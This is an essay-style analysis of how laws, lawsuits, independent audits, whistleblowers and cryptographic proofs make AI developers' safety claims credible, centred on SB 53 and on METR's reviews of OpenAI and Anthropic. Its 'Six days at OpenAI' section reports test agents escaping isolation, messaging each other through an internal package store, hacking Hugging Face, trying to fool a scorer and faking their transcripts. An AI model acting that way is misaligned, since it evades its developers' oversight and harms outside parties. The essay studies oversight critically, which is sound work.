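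SB 53 does more to improve the chance of detection. A developer may not use contracts or threats to stop staff who work on these risks from reporting a violation to the Attorney General. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But the public can't obtain these reports through California's public records law, and losing control of a model usually qualifies as an incident only if someone was hurt or the harm was catastrophic, unless the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for behavior that could breach another company's security.

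New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act differ from SB 53 mainly in their penalties and in who receives the fullest report.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| What the developer must produce | Public framework and a public report on each new model | Public framework | Risk assessments and documentation for the European Commission |
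| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If Tarn had a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Even a 10% chance of that fine would mean an expected loss of $60 million, more than the $50 million Tarn hoped to gain. However, companies that sign the EU's code of practice send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and may publish only a summary. The fine gives them a strong reason to be accurate with the regulator, but it gives less assurance to a member of the public who reads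 only the summary.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with the law. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI assigns the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier requires particular safeguards.

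OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no tiers for any of them, and their system cards had no sections for the four categories. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies could choose their own rules under SB 53 but then had to "follow through".

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it published its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. The company said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the governance framework explains how its practices match regulators' requirements. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of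 control.

Anyone can check whether the tiers are missing, and OpenAI's reported reply did not dispute that they are. It is less clear whether the company had to publish them. If OpenAI assigned tiers but kept them private, it would need to explain why they weren't among the results that SB 53 requires developers to summarise. If it never assigned any, it seems not to have followed its own framework.

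OpenAI's best defence is probably that its Preparedness evaluations are the required assessments under another name. This argument could work for cyber offence, where the company published a detailed rating, but it is weak for loss of control, one of the three kinds of catastrophic risk that SB 53 defines. Harmful manipulation isn't one of the three, and OpenAI may have included it because the EU's code does, so that omission may matter less in California. The preview may also not count as a release, because SB 53 excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation.

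The allegation about loss of control is therefore fairly strong, but there is no public sign that a regulator or court has ruled on it. Even if a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or somewhat more if it counted each missing category separately.

California has sued OpenAI over something else. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a demand for information about cybersecurity incidents and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The office sued on 16 November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53, and news reports of the suit do not mention the risk tiers. The Unfair Competition Law covers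 unlawful as well as deceptive business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under it.

### Older laws against deception

In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

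Investigators may be able to get more out of a company than it publishes on its own. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The admission would be damaging to OpenAI, but the public knows of it only through the office that is suing the company. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

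The state alleges that OpenAI otherwise supplied little in response to the subpoenas except public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but a court can count a very large number of violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation. A false sentence on a popular website could therefore cost much more under the old law than under SB 53.

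Other states have sued under consumer protection law. Florida sued first, in June, and named Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the states have not proved their allegations in court. These suits are mostly about advertising, so they would improve the accuracy of claims aimed at parents more than the accuracy of technical results in system cards.

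The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Brinsa, a consultant, notes in the commentary *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) that the agency has not said which products it is examining or whether it suspects deception. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. Brinsa observes that the word "isolated" might be harmless in one context but a testable claim in another, such as a sales presentation to a business that wants to run AI agents safely.

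The FTC's main weakness is that it usually can't fine a company for a first deception under its general powers. It has to obtain an order before large fines are possible, and they follow only if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A developer already under an order would have far more to lose by making a false claim about the subject the order covers, so its claims on that subject would deserve more weight.

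### When is a safety claim too vague to be false?

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so public investors can now sue over its safety statements. Securities fraud law already covered private sales of its shares, but far more people can now buy them. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits a company from making an untrue statement of an important fact, or a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, in connection with a share sale. Investors who sue must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

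The law is stricter about the registration statement, the document a company files before offering shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who can trace their shares to the offering can sue over an important false statement there without proving that the company knew it was false, so even an honest mistake could cost Anthropic money. A factual claim in that document is therefore better evidence than the same claim in a blog post, and Anthropic's lawyers presumably checked it more carefully.

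Companies often defend themselves by arguing that a statement was "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Tarn's claim to have built its safest model ever would probably qualify. After several disasters, courts have had to decide whether companies' safety statements were puffery.

In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that Massey had told them safety came first and reported flattering injury rates while ignoring serious hazards. Massey argued that its statements were puffery. In 2012, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because investors could reasonably have cared about such statements from a company that emphasized its safety record so heavily. Massey's new owner settled for $265 million, so no jury decided whether the statements were false.

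Federal investigators also found that mine staff had recorded some hazards in internal production books but left them out of the official safety books. Massey was already subject to securities law and mine safety law at the time. The penalties were large, but before the explosion the chance of discovery was apparently too small to deter these omissions.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, investors sued BP over what it had told them about its safety reforms. A federal judge in Houston dismissed the claims based on general expressions of commitment but allowed some based on more definite statements, such as those about how widely BP was applying its new safety management system. The investors alleged that the system did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as the Deepwater Horizon.

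The Securities and Exchange Commission had a much easier case against BP, where the disputed statement was a number. BP had told investors that the damaged well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day, although its own data pointed to much higher figures. A government team later estimated that the flow had been more than ten times as large. BP agreed to pay $525 million.

A published safety framework may be closer to puffery (claims too vague or aspirational to count as fraud) than its readers expect. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code. The court treated the code as a statement of aspirations and held that publishing it did not imply that everyone was obeying it. By that reasoning, a developer would risk more liability by stating "We followed our framework for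 this model" than by publishing the framework.

"We are confident that we complied" is harder to classify. In 2015, the Supreme Court considered a similar statement in a suit by investors against Omnicare, a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if it omits something important about its basis, such as the company's failure to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's confidence about SB 53 is a sincere opinion if the people responsible believe it. The statement would be more informative if OpenAI said who had compared the system cards with the governance framework, and when.

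### Truer but thinner

A lawyer who has read these cases might advise a developer to delete the number, replace "we do" with "we aim to", and avoid describing the safety review. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A commenter in the forum discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly suggested that, under California's ban on false statements, companies would find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts.

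Suppose a new penalty deters honest companies as well as dishonest ones from making claims. Before the penalty, 95% of companies that had finished a review claimed to have finished, and so did 80% of those that hadn't. Afterwards, the figures are 50% and 20%, and the other companies stay silent. A reader who starts out 60% confident that a company finished its review is now 79% confident after hearing the claim, compared with 64% before the penalty. But she hears the claim only 38% of the time, instead of 89%. When a company is silent, her confidence falls only to 48%, because half of the companies that finished a review are silent too.

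California's legislators limited this problem by requiring some disclosures. A large developer must publish a risk summary, so it can't avoid the false-statement ban by saying nothing. If it redacts a document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions. But most of the detail in OpenAI's and Anthropic's best system cards goes beyond what the law requires.

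Developers can also weaken a commitment before they report on it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher alleges that the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments stay in the voluntary policy. If she is right, Anthropic could truthfully report full compliance with the law without doing much.

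OpenAI's two documents fit this pattern less well, because the one it wrote for regulators covers loss of control and, if the Midas Project is right, the voluntary one doesn't. That difference got OpenAI into trouble. The dispute may lead other developers to publish the tiers they promised, or to avoid promising tiers.

Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework written for SB 53 gives a company only limited legal protection. The law requires the company to follow only the framework, but its ban on false statements also covers how the company manages catastrophic risk in general. On a natural reading of the statute, Anthropic could be liable if it falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy for a dangerous model. The law therefore gives readers some reason to trust statements about past compliance with either document, but much less reason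 to trust the promises in the voluntary one.

### Repairs and self-criticism

The law has long dealt with a version of this problem. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops an injured party from using a safety measure taken after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent or its product defective. The drafting committee reasoned that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since careful people also make improvements after accidents they couldn't have foreseen, and that the law should not discourage anyone from making things safer.

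A court may still admit the repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. California's suit against OpenAI is in a state court, where a similar rule applies, so the state would struggle to use the safeguards OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack to prove that the company had been negligent before.

However, several federal appeals courts have held that Rule 407 protects a repair but not the investigation that led to it. If a court took the same view of OpenAI's case, the company's new monitoring system would have some protection, but its report on what went wrong would not. A cautious company might decide to fix the problem and write down as little as possible about the cause.

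Some companies have asked courts for a broader protection, the privilege for self-critical analysis, which would let them withhold honest internal reviews from opponents in lawsuits. It began with a 1970 case in which a federal court in Washington, D.C. refused to give a dead patient's family the minutes of hospital staff meetings about the quality of care. The judge thought doctors would stop criticising one another if their words could be used in a lawsuit.

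Other courts have been sceptical of the privilege. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, refused to let a cruise line withhold its routine safety reviews from a sailor injured on board. It reasoned that companies already have good reasons to do such reviews, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits, and don't usually expect the reviews to stay confidential. In 1996 a California appeals court rejected the privilege because only the state legislature can create privileges.

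This privilege has both a benefit and a drawback for anyone judging a developer's self-reports. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic might criticise a test more frankly if they knew that no opposing lawyer would read their comments. But those comments are the best evidence of whether the published report is accurate, and a company that could hide them would run less risk in publishing a false report. Rule 407 is a better compromise, because it encourages companies to fix a problem without hiding the record of what happened before the fix.

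### When a penalty makes a claim more believable

A penalty makes a claim stronger evidence only if it makes false claims rarer relative to true ones. Vague wording weakens this effect, as poor detection does, because a developer has almost no chance of being fined for a statement that a court could never find false, however large the fine.

If Tarn published the sentence "Safety is at the heart of everything we do", it would probably count as puffery under all these laws, so none of them makes it more credible. "Our safety committee finished its review on 17 March" is specific enough to be false. If it were false, it could cost Tarn $1 million under SB 53, and an employee who knew the truth could safely report it to the Attorney General. That should raise a reader's confidence a little, but if launching on time is worth $50 million to Tarn, the fine would deter it only if it also cared about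 the scandal. If Tarn put the same false sentence in the registration statement for a large share offering, it might have to pay investors for a fall in the share price, possibly billions of dollars. The sentence would then deserve considerably more weight, provided investors had some chance of finding out about the committee's minutes.

The claim "Our model cannot escape its test environment" is also specific, and an escape might show that it is false. Tarn's engineers could sincerely believe the claim and be wrong. But SB 53 can punish carelessness as well as lying, so Tarn has a reason to test the environment by attacking it before making the claim. The claim is stronger evidence if Tarn describes that test.

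## What can outside checks confirm?

If Tarn describes how it attacked its own test environment, readers still have only Tarn's word that it did so. An outsider could check, but what she can confirm depends on what Tarn lets her see and publish. The table lists six kinds of check, beginning with those that rely most on the company's goodwill.

| Check | Does the rule exist? | Did the company follow it? | Is the test result accurate? | Will it keep its promise? |
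|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the company's report | Yes, if the rule is public | No, but a reader can find gaps | No, but a reader can judge what the result supports | No |
| Testing through ordinary access | No | Rarely | Partly, for released models | No |
| Access to staff and internal records | Yes, even for unpublished rules | Often | Often | Only whether it has prepared to |
| Audit with a right to publish | Yes, even for unpublished rules | Often, and the public can learn the answer | Often, and the public can learn the answer | Only whether it has prepared to |
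| Legal compulsion | Yes | Usually, if records exist | Often | No, though a court may be able to enforce it |
| Technical proof | Yes, with a date | Only that records are unaltered | Yes, for a particular model and test | No, though it may expose a breach |

### Reading the report and testing the product

A careful reader can check whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but readers should have given it less weight after the review.

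Anthropic based much of its argument on evidence it didn't publish, including internal tests, a staff survey and its own monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

A reviewer can also ask the company for missing information. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that mattered most to its assessment, though METR could not publish the answers. Such a checklist makes it harder for a company to be vague, but the answers are still self-reports.

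Testing a model directly avoids this problem for some claims. Anyone who buys access to Grok can run a public honesty test on it and compare the score with xAI's. But customers can test only what a company sells. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had hardly sped up, apart from one jump. The company's unreleased models make that argument untenable. An outsider could therefore have tested every product correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion about the company's progress.

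### Six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face allows a direct comparison between a company's account and an outsider's, because both appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covered the whole incident. The company had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Copies of the models, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, left one another messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They also used Artifactory to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

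Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agreed to let them investigate seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It also chose the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July. They first spent two days at OpenAI's offices, then returned twice for a total of six days.

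OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR complained of gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which METR already had. The extra transcripts corrected at least one misunderstanding. METR had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others.

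METR checked whether the new set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from its copy of the message board and looking for the agents that had written them. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the message board data and the transcripts, but to hide missing transcripts it would have had to doctor both consistently. METR still relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign that they weren't.

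The two reports agree on the main events. Both describe an agent finding exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posting them for others to use, and both describe an attack through a malicious dataset the next day. They also agree that the research model was responsible for most of the activity. This agreement is less impressive than it would be between strangers, because METR used OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on METR's work.

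Hugging Face is a more independent source because it had records from its own systems. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it had published its own account on 29 July, with lines of code and other evidence. OpenAI's report was almost all text. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, a claim Hugging Face could have publicly contradicted.

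OpenAI and METR disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that they had "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI did disclose elsewhere in its report that the models had tried to deceive the scorer, but if METR is right, OpenAI's explanation of the attack was misleadingly simple.

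OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked part of the record, for example by making it show one command while another ran. The fakes METR noticed were small experiments. The two statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than the transcripts METR had, but METR guessed that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used similar transcripts.

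METR could not confirm the rest of OpenAI's report. It did not see the report before publication, and the terms of its review excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs. METR therefore did not confirm one of OpenAI's most damaging admissions, that on 27 June its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. The admission is still believable, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to make it up. OpenAI's claim that the settings it uses in ChatGPT can make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer deserves more caution, because it is reassuring and METR did not test it.

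The investigators couldn't question the research model either, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although it was one of the models under investigation. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view. METR also could not rule out that Sol had lied.

A full investigation would be much broader. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and to judge whether the company's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

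### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

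METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. METR had less freedom at OpenAI in August, when the company could redact any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the work.

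This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Its praise should count for less than METR's, because Anthropic could have blocked its criticism.

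The arrangement should let METR check claims that outsiders usually can't, such as whether Anthropic finished a required review before a launch. It might also uncover sincere mistakes, like Anthropic's belief that its test environments were isolated. METR already looked for this kind of mistake in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications.

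Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams of them. He is right about rare problems, but a small team can detect widespread carelessness fairly well if it chooses the records itself. Suppose Tarn has 1,000 review records, 50 of which show that someone skipped a step. An evaluator who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only one record reveals a serious failure, she has a 6% chance of finding it.

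METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report since the announcement. The first, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, published on 5 November, covered automated research. As of late November, METR's list included nothing that METR described as the embedded team's work.

The November review attracted more attention. METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff for 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. By one measure the speedup was 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported in a recent system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because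 it included unreleased models.

METR also considered Anthropic's informal Slack polls on staff productivity very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is not the whole company's. In those polls, staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outside reviewer is useful here because it can reject a number it had no part in producing.

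Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that this left the public relying on METR's judgment more than it would like. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded, "We redacted a lot," but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it does not test the October terms. Whether Anthropic demands similar cuts when the embedded team publishes will be a better test.

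Even with the cuts, the findings gave readers information that Anthropic had not yet given them. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not describe herself as part of that team, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood. Because METR had published first, Anthropic would have to explain any disagreement.

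### Has OpenAI kept its matching pledge?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI partly kept that promise through its November agreements with four outside assessors, but Apollo Research faces stricter limits on publishing what staff say than any reported for METR at Anthropic.

OpenAI has also let outsiders test one of its safeguards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its agents and found several new weaknesses. Their work is useful evidence about the system, but OpenAI promised standing access, which a three-week project does not provide. Outsiders can judge the pledge better when the four assessors publish their findings.

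### From invitation to obligation

METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A company that expects bad findings could choose not to invite anyone, so readers need to know whether a developer without an auditor has refused one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated there that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement is easy to provide and helps readers judge how much they are missing.

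Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants to make such audits routine. He and his colleagues propose that auditors get secure access to non-public information, check a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They also suggest grades of assurance, ranging from a short review with limited access to an audit designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. These grades could help readers distinguish six days at OpenAI from a permanent office at Anthropic without studying the contracts.

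Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which provides for independent evaluation. No law enforces the accord, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. A signature shows that a company has publicly accepted independent evaluation, and critics can hold the company to that promise, but it doesn't show that an auditor has examined anything.

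Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so a developer can't wait for a good year to invite an auditor. California's registry of auditors is meant to help readers tell qualified auditors from consultants who merely sell certificates. Neither measure guarantees a candid report, because the auditor also needs access to the right records and someone outside the company has to see the result.

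A government that can compel answers doesn't need the company's consent. California's Attorney General used this power to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Compulsion is the best way to check whether a company followed its rule in a past case, because investigators can demand the minutes and question the people who wrote them. But investigators can't obtain records that nobody made, they usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and they may keep their findings secret for years.

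### What mathematics can prove

Technical proof relies on calculations that an outsider can repeat. The simplest version uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer derives from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. Suppose Tarn's safety committee finishes its minutes on 17 March and Tarn publishes their hash that day, which reveals nothing about the contents. If a regulator later obtains the minutes, she can calculate the hash herself. A match shows that the document existed by 17 March and that nobody has changed it since.

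OpenAI could have used this method to prove how it had interpreted its autonomy condition before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. But a dishonest company could publish the hashes of two contradictory memos and later reveal only the convenient one. The public would need to know how many documents the company had registered and what each was about.

Hashes can also help verify test results. A company could publish the hash of a model's weights, then run a test on a secure chip that signs a record of which model produced which answers. An outsider could then confirm the score without access to the weights. Cryptographic proofs can do something similar without a special chip, although producing one takes far more computation than running the model. None of these methods can show that the test was good or that the committee's minutes were accurate when written.

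Outside checks also depend on records that nobody has tampered with beforehand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to fake parts of their own transcripts, and a hash would have shown only that the faked transcripts hadn't changed since they were hashed. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as their most critical security systems.

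### Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees can reveal things that auditors didn't think to ask about. They may know that an internal safety agreement exists, that a manager overruled a committee, or that a review took ten minutes. Their accounts are especially useful for checking a company's claim that it followed its own rules. For example, a former OpenAI researcher revealed that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 without the joint safety board's approval.

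A former employee's allegation has limits as evidence. She may have seen only part of a decision or be angry about losing her job, and she often can't take documents with her. Her allegation is much stronger if an auditor can use it to find the relevant records. This is one reason METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, who might answer differently if their manager were present.

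Silence from employees is stronger evidence that a developer kept its commitments when more of them would know about a violation. Suppose 200 people would know if Tarn had skipped a review, and each has a 1% chance of speaking out. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, so silence is fairly reassuring. If only five people would know, the chance is about 5%, and silence is almost no evidence. But employees don't decide independently, because the same contract or fear can keep all of them quiet. Laws such as SB 53 that protect staff who report violations therefore also make the silence of other employees more informative.

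### Dependent auditors, leaks and easy standards

Critics of these arrangements worry that the companies choose their own auditors. The Gujarat trial showed that this can fail badly when the company also pays the auditor. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens during the Hugging Face investigation.

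Access probably matters more to METR than the tokens, since it could not investigate without access. METR admitted in its August report that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission is credible because it damages METR's claim to independence.

There is some evidence that auditors can criticise a developer without losing access. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's Risk Report in May, and in October Anthropic gave it more access, though a harsher verdict might still have been punished. A stronger safeguard would be for a regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to every large developer. Rules against conflicts of interest also help. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli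 Claude*, evaluators at Anthropic must be independent of the company and may not, for example, own its shares.

Companies worry more about leaks, because every outsider with access is another person a hacker could target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason to make evaluators work on the company's computers and to keep some secrets off limits, as Anthropic does. It is a weaker reason to restrict what evaluators publish, since a finding that a company skipped a review would not help an attacker. When publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a second evaluator or a regulator could read the unredacted version and say whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion.

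Gallagher raises a different objection, that an audit is only as demanding as the standard behind it. She expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, because she thinks it designed the framework to be easy to pass. She thinks AVERI's work on verification will not be enough without better standards. She points to accounting, where companies don't write the rules that auditors apply to them. In the United States, a private board of experts writes those rules, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

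Gallagher also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Governments would decide what safety outcomes they wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition could produce better methods, but it could also reward the most lenient bodies if developers could choose among them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued against detailed legal standards, saying the technology is changing too fast for officials to define them.

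While this dispute continues, an auditor can report separately on whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good. METR did something like the second in May, when it judged Anthropic's reasoning inadequate without accusing the company of breaking a rule. If auditors may answer only the first question, a developer with an undemanding framework can pass every year.
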